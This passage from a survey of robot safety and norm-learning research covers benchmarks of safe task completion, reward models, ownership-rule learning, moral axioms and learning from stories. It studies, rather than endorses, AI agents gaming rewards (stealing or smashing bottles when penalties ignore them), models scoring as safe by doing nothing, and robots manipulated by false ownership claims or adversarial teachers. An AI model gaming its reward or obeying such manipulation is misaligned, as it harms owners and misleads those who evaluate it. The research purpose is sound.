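| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 22 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, GR00T finished 60% of its trials and safely finished 11% of its trials. Another model, π0, finished 17.5% of its trials on the last four tasks, none of them safely.

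The published figures contain two probable errors. Every percentage for GR00T is a multiple of four, which fits 25 trials per task better than the stated 30. For the stove, the paper gives an average health of 0.2192, but the 8% of trials without damage would alone bring the average to 8. The intended figure is presumably 21.92, which the table above rounds to 22.

These rates are low partly because the researchers designed the tasks to include tempting shortcuts and counted wear on the robot's own arm as damage. Other tests find a smaller gap. In *RoboPRO* (2026), three policies succeeded in 47%, 40% and 61% of trials in cluttered scenes, but scored 33%, 28% and 48% on a measure that also considers safety. In *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) audited seven models, including GR00T,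 and also found violations in successful runs.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether safe demonstrations also help large models. They assembled 8,000 demonstrations that completed their tasks and passed an automatic safety check. Training on these raised the rate of safe completion from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model. But the robots still broke a safety rule in 21% to 42% of the runs in which they engaged with the task, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not solve this problem. In two of the six families of tasks, no model reached 2% safe completion.

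Before the extra training, some models in the same experiments looked safe, keeping the safety rules in 78% to 83% of runs, largely because they often did nothing. Safe completion gives no credit for this, since a robot that doesn't move scores zero.

### From the simulator to a real arm

Balaji and colleagues transferred policies for two tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water, from the simulator to a real Franka Panda arm. For each task, they ran ten trials with a policy trained on the demonstrations without feedback and ten with one trained on the filtered episodes. Real objects have no health value, so the researchers recorded visible accidents, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop.

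| Outcome | Trained without feedback | Trained on filtered episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 trials to 3, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is a fall of 60 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms, though the paper calls it a 60% reduction. According to Balaji and colleagues' project page, the arm kept further from the laptop when pouring, and it made room for the cereal box by pushing aside a box of crackers instead of the glass bottles.

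According to the project page, the baseline policy was trained on all the data, but according to the paper, it was trained only on the demonstrations without feedback. If the paper is right, the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the filtered set included demonstrations by people who had watched the health bars and the baseline's training data did not.

Both versions also received the objects' positions as numbers, with no camera images, so the trials don't test whether a robot can recognise a fragile object by sight. They are still good evidence that careful movements learned in a simulator carry over to a real arm.

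### Fragility set by hand

Somebody has to choose α, β, Λ and the threshold for each object. The published list gives values for 18 things, including the robot, and defaults for everything else. It rates a beer bottle as fragile as a wineglass, but gives a wine bottle a threshold more than three times as high. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are approximations, and say users can start from the values for a similar object and adjust them. They expect language models could do much of this work.

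Huang and colleagues use a different method that would make the rule easier to extend. They built a database of 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with 60 properties, including "fragile". Some entries come from the simulator's data, some follow from common-sense rules, and others were supplied with the help of a language model and then checked by the researchers. A safety rule about fragile things applies to any object with that label, but the label doesn't specify how hard a robot may press, so a damage formula would still need numbers for that.

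The health values also don't reflect what an object is for. A robot that puts a log on the fire destroys the log but receives no penalty, because the designer tracks only the robot's health in that task. This works as long as an object has one role throughout a task, but if the robot had to carry an egg to the pan and then crack it, the designer would need to stop tracking the egg before the robot cracked it. Every vase also has the same settings, so the penalty for breaking an heirloom is the same as for breaking a vase the owner was about to throw away.

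### The lamp and the pitcher

A robot can also damage an object it never touches. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has snagged on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot could obey a rule to keep its arm clear of the pitcher and the cord could still drag the pitcher to the floor.

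The measure in *OopsieVerse* would register this accident if the program tracked the pitcher, because the pitcher would lose health on landing, no matter what had pulled it. In that respect, a measure based on outcomes is better than a rule about the arm. But the robot can learn from the accident only if something like it happens during training. Without a tangled cord in the demonstrations, the filter has nothing to remove, and without one in the simulator, the penalty never applies. Tsai and colleagues point out more generally that evidence for learned safe behaviour depends on what the designers scored, what the robot experienced and the test conditions.

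One proposed experiment keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same and changes only the route of the cord, so that moving the lamp pulls the pitcher in one version but not in the other. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has learned at most to avoid touching pitchers.

When the robot can't see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask the user. If it ends up leaving the lamp where it is, they would count the task as failed but the protection as successful. The safe completion measure doesn't make this distinction, so a robot that leaves the lamp alone scores zero, the same as one that smashes the pitcher.

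Stopping partway can also do damage. Tsai and colleagues cite a trial in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it, because its control program did not model the liquid. When the program did, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees instead of 22.3.

### Why a judge needs to see failures

Outside a simulator, trainers need another way to detect bad behaviour. One option is a reward model, a neural network that takes a video of a robot and the instruction it was given, and scores how well the robot did. Trainers can use the scores to reward the robot or to choose among possible actions. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that these models need many more examples of robots behaving badly.

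Researchers tested three reward models on videos of real robots that people had already rated, and measured how often each model ranked a pair of videos in the same order as people did. Guessing would give 50%. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for tasks with tools. In another video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models still predicted high rewards.

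Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of successes. In a recording of a successful run, later frames nearly always show the robot closer to the goal. One of the three models, ReWind, is trained on target scores that rise steadily with time, and its negative examples are altered recordings of successful runs. A model can do well on such data by tracking only progress, regardless of how the robot achieves it.

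Tian and colleagues tested whether seeing examples of failure first would help GPT-5, a general vision-language model, score new videos. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. On the hardest tasks, tool use and pouring, the videos helped only when each came with a score for every moment, and accuracy then improved by about 10%.

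The experiment gives only modest support for such a broad claim. The failures came from the same tasks that the model then judged, so the experiment doesn't show whether a video of a smashed plate would help a model recognise a smashed lamp. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and a newer model might need less help.

Tian and colleagues answer several objections. Web training data already include plenty of accidents, but few of those examples involve robots or come with a person's verdict on what the robot did. Cameras miss force and touch, but the human evaluators didn't need to feel the failures to recognise them. Some researchers would rather make reward models estimate their own uncertainty than collect dangerous data. Tian and colleagues reply that a model's tendency to approve failures is very hard to correct when all the available data are successes. This reply seems the strongest,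 because it applies however capable the model is.

Their argument is compatible with the cereal box result, where removing the harmful demonstrations made the robot safer. A policy that copies its data will also copy the breakages, but a reward model needs examples of both breakages and successes to tell them apart. A laboratory could therefore remove damaging recordings from the policy's training data and keep them for the reward model. Tian and colleagues complain that public robot datasets mostly leave such recordings out.

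They also call for simulated failures to complement real ones. A simulator with health values could record the damage at every time step of these failures, similar to the moment-by-moment scores that helped on the hardest tasks. A reward model trained on this data would also reflect the simulator's fragility settings, including the beer bottle's.

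## Robots taught by people about ownership, and what bad teachers do

A simulated vase's health value records how badly a robot has damaged the vase, but not who owns it. Ownership often decides whether the damage was wrong, as with the chipped mug. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learns from people who owns what and what it may do with their belongings. In the experiments, the robot's possible actions are picking up, collecting and throwing away objects. Throwing an object away is not quite the same as breaking it, but the owner also loses the object.

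### Owners, rules and exceptions

The robot's program keeps a list of rules, each forbidding one action under certain conditions. For example, the rule "Forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to a person it knows about. Conditions can also refer to an object's colour or location. The robot is allowed to do anything that no rule forbids, a default that Gaus and Nichols call natural liberty.

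The program also stores permissions and bans for single objects, and checks them before the robot acts. This allows for exceptions, so a robot may handle everything Blake owns except one favourite pencil. An owner could also give it permission to throw away one chipped mug.

The program stores a probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it together. Suppose the program has only one person on record, Alexis, and gives a 75% probability that she owns a certain wallet. The rule against throwing away people's things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75, and the robot follows the rule if that strength is above a threshold set by the user. The robot keeps the wallet if the threshold is 0.7 and throws it out if the threshold is 0.8.

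### What one interruption can teach

Tan and colleagues imagine a robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" This tells the robot that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick up this mug, and that the reason is that Casey owns it. People may also give the robot only one of these facts at a time.

To learn a rule from single cases, the program starts with a very broad one, "never pick up anything" for example. It then searches for conditions to add, so that the rule still covers the mug but covers as few as possible of the objects the robot is allowed to pick up. The program keeps the rule if it wrongly covers few enough allowed objects. When someone later allows an action that a rule forbids, the program looks for a description that fits the allowed object but few forbidden ones, and excludes objects that fit it from the rule. A ban on picking up Casey's things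 could then become a ban on picking up only those outside the kitchen.

A person can also state a rule directly. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff". The program therefore narrows a stated rule if it conflicts with cases the program has seen, but never widens one.

To apply a rule about owners, the robot needs to know who they are, and people won't tell it about every object. It estimates the rest from each object's position and colour and from when each person last handled it, since things that lie together often belong to the same person. It can also reason backwards from a ban, using Bayes' rule:

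P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose Casey is the only person the robot knows, the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a cup is Casey's, and its only rule is against throwing away people's things. Someone then forbids it to throw away the cup. Nothing else would explain the ban, so the probability that Casey owns the cup rises to 0.3 / 0.3, or 100%. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, and the light is so poor that the cup has an even chance of being red, the probability of a ban beforehand is 0.65. The ban then raises the probability that Casey owns the cup only to 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%.

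A ban can also surprise the robot because the robot's rules are wrong. The program looks for new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions and bans people have given conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what. Tan and colleagues wanted the program to weigh rules and owners together, but they had no principled way to judge beforehand how plausible each rule was.

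### Single cases and stated rules

The researchers tested the program on a simulated tabletop with 20 blocks. Three people owned five each, and five belonged to nobody. The program had to learn not to throw away anyone's blocks, not to pick up the second person's, and not to collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer, averaged over 100 runs, by the number of blocks for which the program had received permissions and bans.

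| Blocks covered by the lessons | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that allows everything would score 58.3%. When the owners were known and the lessons covered at least half of the blocks, the learned rules generally meant much the same as the real ones. With fewer lessons or uncertain owners, they often meant something quite different that happened to fit, as with the four scoldings.

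The experiments never directly test whether the robot follows ownership rules better after learning them or after being told them. The nearest comparison measures how accurately the program identified the owners of new blocks, which was 89.7% when it had learned the rules from cases and 89.6% when it was given them. With the backward reasoning switched off, it scored 90.4%. The researchers had told it the true owners of the other blocks, so the rules had little to add. The similar scores show that learned rules did not spoil the robot's beliefs about owners, but not that learning rules works as well as being told them.

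Stating the rules would probably have worked better than teaching them through single cases. The program learned the rules with 99.5% accuracy from a verdict on each of three actions for each of 20 blocks, but three short sentences can convey the same rules. Tan and colleagues suggest that people correct a wrongly learned rule by stating the right one. The advantage of single cases is that the person only has to object when the robot reaches for the wrong thing, without working out the rule.

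However, someone has to be there to object. In a further test, the robot had to collect all the blocks, or throw them all away, without knowing the rules or the owners, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes per 20 blocks in both tasks. A robot that learned nothing would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. Some of the mistakes were blocks that the robot wrongly left alone, but owners could have lost the other blocks if no one had been there to stop it.

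### "That's mine"

Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the program on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Baxter is clearing a table and is about to throw away a red object when a user named Xuan says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter leaves it and the other red objects alone, having correctly guessed that the others are Xuan's too. A second user, Jake, then orders Baxter to throw the object away, and Baxter refuses and apologises. When Jake claims that the object is his alone and repeats the order, Baxter throws it away.

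The demonstration shows that the ban depends on who the owner is, which is what people would want if Jake is telling the truth. But the program can't tell whether he is. It estimates ownership from where an object lay and who had handled it, but a spoken claim replaces that estimate instead of being weighed against it. Baxter therefore accepts "that's mine" without checking, as the Nao accepted "I will catch you". The program also doesn't record who gave permission for a single object, so a guest's permission to throw out the mug counts as much as the owner's.

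*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its program stores each person's statements separately and, before acting, checks what the relevant person would permit. The paper's examples concern medical records, but the method would also work for belongings. If an owner says "don't throw out my things" and later "you may throw out the chipped mug", the mug becomes an exception. If she says these in the opposite order, the later ban cancels the permission. A narrow ban, such as "don't throw out the vase", limits a broad permission to clear the shelf, whichever came first.

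Designers can also choose the program's default for when a person has said nothing. Olson and colleagues recommend forbidding sensitive actions until someone allows them, and allowing harmless ones, such as walking, by default. Throwing away other people's things is surely a sensitive action. All this protects the object on Baxter's table only if the program has identified Xuan as the relevant person.

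### A robot that learned to pay

A rule about "anything that belongs to someone" can protect objects that no lesson mentioned, because it refers to ownership rather than to particular things. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) measured how much a description of this kind helps a robot that learns by trial and error. Their simulated robot, Robby, has to get a pack of batteries from a shop and pay for it.

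The designers wrote the norms themselves. A Buyer must get the Goods and then Pay at the PayPlace. A separate list, called the grounding, matches these terms to particular things, so that Robby is the Buyer and the battery is the Goods. As Robby moves around the shop, a program checks Robby's actions so far against the norms and gives it 1 point once it has fulfilled all of them. Robby learns only the behaviour that earns the point.

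One version of Robby received 162 numbers about its surroundings, including what kind of object each of its sensor beams was hitting. The other received 39, which identified only the things relevant to the norms and marked everything else as simply present. The first version learned to buy the battery in a shop with three items, but in a shop with 13 items it succeeded in only one of ten training runs. The second succeeded in almost all of its runs in the larger shop.

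The reduced version had less to learn, since it didn't have to tell the other 12 items apart. It learned to find whatever counted as the Goods, take it, and go to wherever counted as the PayPlace. When Tomic and colleagues changed the grounding to make a drill the Goods instead of the battery, Robby bought the drill without further training. A robot trained on the full input would have to be retrained, because it would have learned to go to the battery itself.

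The researchers then used the same policy for Forky, a slower robot that had to lift a box from a conveyor belt in a factory yard and leave it at a disposal hatch. Forky succeeded in most attempts. A policy trained from scratch in the factory achieved almost nothing in 4 million steps.

But leaving a box at a hatch isn't payment, so the robots carried over a habit of fetching one thing and taking it to a certain place. People also told the robots what counted as the Goods each time, and the experiments didn't test whether Robby could work out by itself which things it has to pay for. The norms in these experiments didn't cover leaving the shop either. A later experiment added the rule that Robby must pay before going out of the door, and the reduced version, given points for each norm it fulfilled along the way, again learned best.

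### Right only if the teachers are

Baxter can be no better than the people who correct it. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that the same is true of any machine that learns its norms only from what people say and do. His main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day, after it picked up racist and misogynistic remarks from users.

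Olson argues that even a robot that has been taught correctly doesn't know that breaking vases is wrong. Suppose its owners have correctly taught it this. They could easily have taught it the opposite if they had been joking, tired or malicious. The robot would then have concluded that breaking vases is fine, even though breaking them would still be wrong. Olson concludes that the robot's present belief isn't knowledge because it is correct only by luck.

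Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, borrows the example of Gullible Joe from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Joe believes his friends when they joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if the moon turned out to be cheese, he wouldn't have known it. He could at least check the moon with instruments, but no instrument can detect that something ought not to be done. Olson argues that a person can justify a norm only by appealing to a more basic one, and that this chain of justifications has to end somewhere. He therefore wants to give machines a few moral axioms, which are norms they hold from the start and that no teaching can change.

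The argument depends on Olson's open assumption that some moral norms are true whatever anyone believes. For a household robot, the argument needs only the weaker assumption that the owner's wishes about her vase stay the same whatever a visitor tells the robot. As Olson says, a robot that relies on the visitor is then right only by luck. But the owner's wishes are facts, and the robot can look for other evidence of them, such as how carefully she walks around the vase, so axioms are not the only possible protection against a bad teacher.

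### The Inverted World

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) tested whether moral axioms can protect a learner whose teachers are all wrong. Their program learns from statements that a behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible in a given context. It combines the evidence for each behaviour and adopts a judgement when the support is strong enough. An earlier paper on the program, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), raised the question of what would keep it from learning racial stereotypes.

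The new version has five axioms. It must not harm an agent, act unfairly, hinder anyone's freedom or hinder anyone's access to resources, and it must help others. To judge whether someone may kick a dog, the program assumes that a person is kicking one and searches a large store of facts about the world. It finds that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so kicking a dog is impermissible. A judgement derived from an axiom overrides anything people have taught the program, however often they repeat that kicking dogs is good. Where no axiom applies, the program follows what people have taught it.

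The test cases came from psychologists' studies of whether people distinguish morality from convention. People typically say that eating with one's fingers would be fine if an authority allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Olson and Forbus took 109 transgressions, 34 moral and 75 conventional, and reversed the verdict on each. In this "Inverted World", everyone teaches that people should hit each other, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers. The researchers trained the program on these lessons with and without the axioms.

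| Result after training in the Inverted World | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| – cases that depend on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| – cases that depend on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions adopted as taught | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked nearly all the bad moral teaching and only one harmless custom, talking back to teachers, which the program classed as a kind of harm.

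Prohibitions worked where duties failed for a logical reason. If harming is forbidden, every particular way of harming is forbidden too, so one general ban covers kicking, hitting and anything else the program recognises as harm. A rule against breaking things would work the same way. If helping is obligatory, no particular way of helping is necessarily obligatory, because a person could help in some other way. The program therefore had no grounds to reject the lesson that one should not help an injured person.

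Some of this result was certain in advance, because a program that believes its teachers will fail when they are all wrong, and bad teaching can't change a judgment based on an axiom that overrides it. The experiment mainly tested whether the program could connect each act with an axiom, and the researchers helped it by adding missing concepts to the store of facts by hand. They also chose the label that fitted the axioms where psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional. Olson's 2025 version has seven axioms, including bans on lying and on breaking agreements, and he supplied 120 further facts and 20 rules for it.

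None of the axioms mentions property. Stealing was among the moral cases, so the program could evidently connect some property offences with an axiom, but a vase isn't an agent and smashing one isn't obviously harm. The Nao's definition of "unsafe" had a similar gap. An engineer could add an axiom against destroying other people's belongings, and it would hold however many people told the robot to smash things. But it wouldn't stop Jake, who doesn't dispute the rule and only claims that the object is his. The teachers in the Inverted World reversed judgements but not facts, so the experiment didn't test lies about ownership, which are probably an easier way to get somebody's vase destroyed.

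### Who chooses the axioms

People choose the axioms too, so a robot that has them still depends on what somebody told it. Olson raises this objection himself in the 2022 paper. An axiom may be no more than "because God says we should", with the engineer as God. His argument about luck also seems to apply, since an engineer in a slightly different world might have written different axioms. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society, but he takes the objection seriously and doesn't claim to have answered it. But a more abstract axiom relies more on the facts that connect it to particular acts, such as whether a dog counts as an agent, and people write those facts too.

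The axioms are also explicit instructions, which a purely bottom-up learner was supposed to do without. A defender can concede this and still argue that a few fixed rules can limit what a machine learns without replacing the learning. The experiment supports this fairly well, since the program with five axioms could still learn 74 customs that nobody had to write into it. Five rules are also few enough for people to read and debate. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for traffic. A program learns how to behave at a pedestrian crossing by observing drivers who obey the rules, and one rule written by an expert covers situations that those drivers never met.

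The psychologist Bertram Malle wants a community, rather than an engineer, to choose the rules a robot follows. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), he compares the robot to a newborn child, which learns the norms of its community. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a procedure. Researchers first ask members of the community where the robot will work which norms apply there, and build a starting list from the answers. A program then plays a game in which it proposes actions for a given situation and people tell it what they think of them. The researchers revise the list, repeat the process in virtual reality, and let a physical robot work among people only once it reliably follows the norms.

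This more democratic approach protects a robot from a single bad teacher. If each person independently gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, a majority of three is wrong about 3% of the time and a majority of nine about 0.1% of the time. It doesn't help when the errors aren't independent, as with Tay's users, or in the Inverted World, where the majority is always wrong. A fixed axiom would still help there, so a robot could reasonably have both.

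It is less clear how well a community would supply a rule against breaking things. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. People listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place, and agreed less about the prohibitions. But prohibitions applied to more places. Of the 80 most common, 46% appeared for only one place, compared with 87.5% of the most common prescriptions.

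It may be worth asking people directly about bans that apply almost everywhere, because they are unlikely to think of them when looking at a particular place. Few people shown a picture of a library will write that one must not smash the lamps. For a robot nurse, the researchers would also consult hospital manuals and training materials, which may already include such rules.

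## Rules drawn from stories, crowd judgements and injury reports

People have already written down how others should behave, or what happened when they didn't, in hospital manuals and many other records. A robot that could learn from these records would not need someone beside it to correct each mistake. Three research groups have tried this with different material. One turned short stories into a reward function, another trained a neural network on 1.7 million moral judgements, and a third had an AI model write rules about photographs and tested those rules partly on questions based on hospital injury reports.

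### What storytellers leave out

Nobody has written a manual that lists everything a culture expects of people. Riedl (2016) proposes in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that computers learn these expectations from the culture's stories, since the heroes mostly act according to its values, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world.

Stories are a poor record of prohibitions, though. Riedl points out that people write for readers who already know how the world works, so they leave out what everyone knows. A news report about a bank robbery covers only what made that robbery different from others. Compliance with a prohibition is therefore as hard to see in stories as it is in daily life. A clever reader can often infer the norm, because an event worth telling is often an exception to it, but a program that counts what usually happens in stories can't. Riedl proposes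 asking people to write deliberately typical stories about everyday situations.

Even a fable about damage can teach a learner the wrong lesson. One of Riedl's examples is the tale in which George Washington confesses to chopping down a cherry tree. The moral is about honesty, but a learner that imitated Washington would have to chop down the tree before confessing.

### The pharmacy errand

Riedl's group called its system Quixote, after the knight in Cervantes's novel. The knight reads about chivalrous heroes and decides to behave as they do (Flood, 2016, *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests*).

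Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried the method in a small grid world where an agent has to leave its house and come back with medicine. Strong drugs are better than weak ones, but buying them takes a prescription as well as money. The agent can get money at the bank and a prescription from either of two doctors, though each examination fails one time in four. It can also steal what it needs. If the designer rewards it only for bringing home the strong drugs, it will tend to steal them, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

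Quixote builds a different reward function from stories about the errand. It first combines the stories into a plot graph, which records the events, the order some of them must follow, and the pairs that never occur in the same story. For example, the agent must withdraw money before it buys anything, and no story contains both getting and not getting a prescription from the same doctor. The program then expands the graph into a tree in which every path from the root is one acceptable story. The pharmacy graph gave 213 stories and a tree with 827 nodes.

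While the agent acts, the program keeps track of its place in the tree. Whenever the agent does something that continues a story, it receives

reward = 10 × (share of the stories that contain this event)

and it loses 1 point in every other situation. Keeping track of the place in the tree matters because stories are full of actions that anyone can repeat. Without it, the agent could collect points forever by walking in and out of the bank.

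Suppose the honest errand consists of eight events that occur in every story, with 40 ordinary steps between them. Each event earns 10 points and each ordinary step loses 1, so the errand earns 80 − 40 = 40 points. A thief who goes straight to the pharmacy and back in 15 ordinary steps earns 10 points for leaving the house. If the stories reach the pharmacy only by way of the bank, nothing else the thief does continues a story, so the thief's total is 10 − 15 = −5 points.

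After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned to get examined, withdraw money, buy the strong drugs and go home. When the first examination failed, it went to the other doctor, and when both failed, it bought the weak drugs. It didn't steal in any of the three cases.

In Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl's *Learning from Stories*, people watched pairs of recordings and chose the more humanlike agent. Of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing home either drug, 74 favoured the agent trained on stories, 20 favoured the other agent and 14 were ties. This is good evidence that the method changes how the agent runs its errand, but weaker evidence that crowds can teach an agent not to steal, because the researchers wrote the pharmacy stories themselves.

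### The same method in a bank

For another experiment, Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, did use stories from the crowd. Paid workers wrote 60 stories, in short sentences, about a bank robbery involving a robber called John and a teller called Sally. The program grouped sentences with similar meanings into events, worked out the orders in which the events could happen, and matched them to the 97 actions available in a simulated bank.

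When the researchers rewarded John only for leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left. They counted this as a failure because in every story John has some contact with Sally or the police. When trained on the stories, the characters acted out a robbery like those the workers had described. But when the program accepted loose matches between sentences and actions, John earned rewards for many different story events just by showing Sally his gun.

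So the same method produces a paying customer in one world and a bank robber in the other. According to a Georgia Tech press release, Quixote learns to act like a story's protagonist rather than its antagonist, but in the bank the protagonist is the robber. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the host suggested that the researchers were putting their own values into the robot, and Riedl answered that the values come from whoever they choose to tell the stories.

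A forum post, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, quotes Riedl as saying that the agent at the pharmacy has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal". The reward function supports this description. It has no term for theft, and the agent loses 1 point for stealing, as it does for any other step outside the story. The agent avoids stealing only because it earns more reward that way. Harrison and Riedl see it as an advantage that the agent can leave the story when another route is more efficient.

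This is a serious weakness for a rule against breaking things. Suppose a stand of glass bottles is in the agent's way inside the pharmacy. If the agent walks round it, it takes two extra steps and loses 2 points. If it walks through, it loses nothing, because the reward ignores smashed bottles, as it did for the robot carrying the box. The storytellers could have protected the bottles only by writing that the customer walks round them, and they had never seen the shop. Harrison and Riedl rely on trial and error to fill in everything between two events of a story, and most things would get broken during those movements.

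*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) also expresses doubt that stories contain enough detail to teach something as complicated as driving. In *Story Shaping* (2023), an agent rewards itself for performing a story's actions and for encountering its objects and places. The paper reports that this visibly changed how agents behaved without making them worse at their tasks. But this method also rewards the agent for what the story contains, so it doesn't directly protect things the story leaves out.

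### A textbook of 1.7 million judgements

A more direct way to learn what people disapprove of is to ask them. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled 1.7 million of people's judgements about everyday situations and used them to train Delphi, a neural network that takes a short description of an action and returns a verdict such as "It's rude".

Prohibitions are much easier to find in a collection of people's judgements than in stories, because people asked about a bad action will condemn it even if they would never have thought to mention it. The judgements also include exceptions. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels throwing a ball as acceptable, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude.

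A list of forbidden words could not produce these verdicts, which make the kind of distinctions that the egg and the parcel require. But they depend on the description including the relevant facts. When the preschooler wants a ball thrown out of the window, for example, Delphi could take account of the road outside only if a person or another program had mentioned it.

On judgements that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of training, Delphi gave the correct answer 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 without this training, scored 60.2%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching. By 2025, however, general models with no special moral training agreed with people on about nine in ten questions about injuries. The questions were different, so the scores aren't comparable, but the later results make it hard to argue that general models need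 such teaching to learn common moral judgements.

An accuracy of 92.8% also means about one wrong verdict in 14, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training data. Members of the public sent Delphi more than four million questions of their own. Jiang and colleagues describe the answers as surprisingly good, but acknowledge that the model has pervasive biases and makes inconsistent judgements. The inconsistency alone would make Delphi unreliable for protecting a vase, because an agent that was refused permission to break it might get permission by rewording the question.

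Delphi only issues verdicts, but other programs can act on them. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers have since used it to steer reinforcement-learning agents in text-based games towards socially acceptable behaviour. These agents learn prohibitions from Delphi, which learned them from crowd judgements.

### Approval and rightness

"Correct" in these results means that Delphi gave the same verdict as people did, and people can approve of something wrong. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say that a helper may throw away a chipped mug that has been standing in a shared kitchen for weeks. A model that predicts the majority's answer will also give a yes, which counts as correct. But the mug's owner may well be among the other 30, and a helper that followed the model would throw away her mug even if the model had 100% accuracy.

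Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that Delphi confuses descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right and wrong, with normative ethics, which concerns what is right and wrong. They argue that even a diverse and representative sample of 1.7 million judgements would be useful only for descriptive ethics. A description of people's opinions can report that they disagree, but Delphi returns a single verdict, as a system must if people are to act on its answers. Talat and colleagues add that Delphi's makers list "judge" as the last stage of a machine ethics system, which suggests that they intended it to make moral judgements from the start.

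Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model that predicts people's judgements, and they defend this approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed finding patterns in the moral opinions of many people, and in 1971 he added constraints from a theory of justice. In the resulting process, which he called reflective equilibrium, people adjust the theory to fit common moral sense in some cases and reject widely held beliefs that are unjust in others. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step in the bottom-up half of this process, to which others would have to add the top-down half.

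This answer is reasonable for the research programme but less convincing for the model. Without the top-down half, Delphi has no way to identify when the crowd is wrong, and so no grounds for rejecting a popular injustice. Its outputs are also worded as verdicts ("It's rude") rather than as descriptions of opinion ("Most people would call this rude"). That distinction disappears once a robot uses Delphi to decide what to do, however Delphi's makers describe the model.

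The gap between what people approve of and what is right matters more for some rules than for others. The general rule against smashing other people's belongings is almost certainly both approved of and right, so a survey is a good source for it. The exceptions depend on what the particular owner wants, and a survey of strangers contains no information about that.

### Rules from altered photographs

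Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, also begin with records, but they produce a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that an engineer puts at the start of a model's prompt. The idea comes from written principles for training language models, though here the model uses the rules when it answers a question, not during its training.

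The raw material is video from robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. Most of it shows nothing dangerous, so the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, make it dangerous:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, looks at a frame from the video and proposes a change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
2. An image generator produces the altered picture.
3. Gemini invents several situations that the picture could show. For each one, it writes instructions that would be desirable, undesirable or neutral.
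4. Gemini also writes rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions, for instance "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

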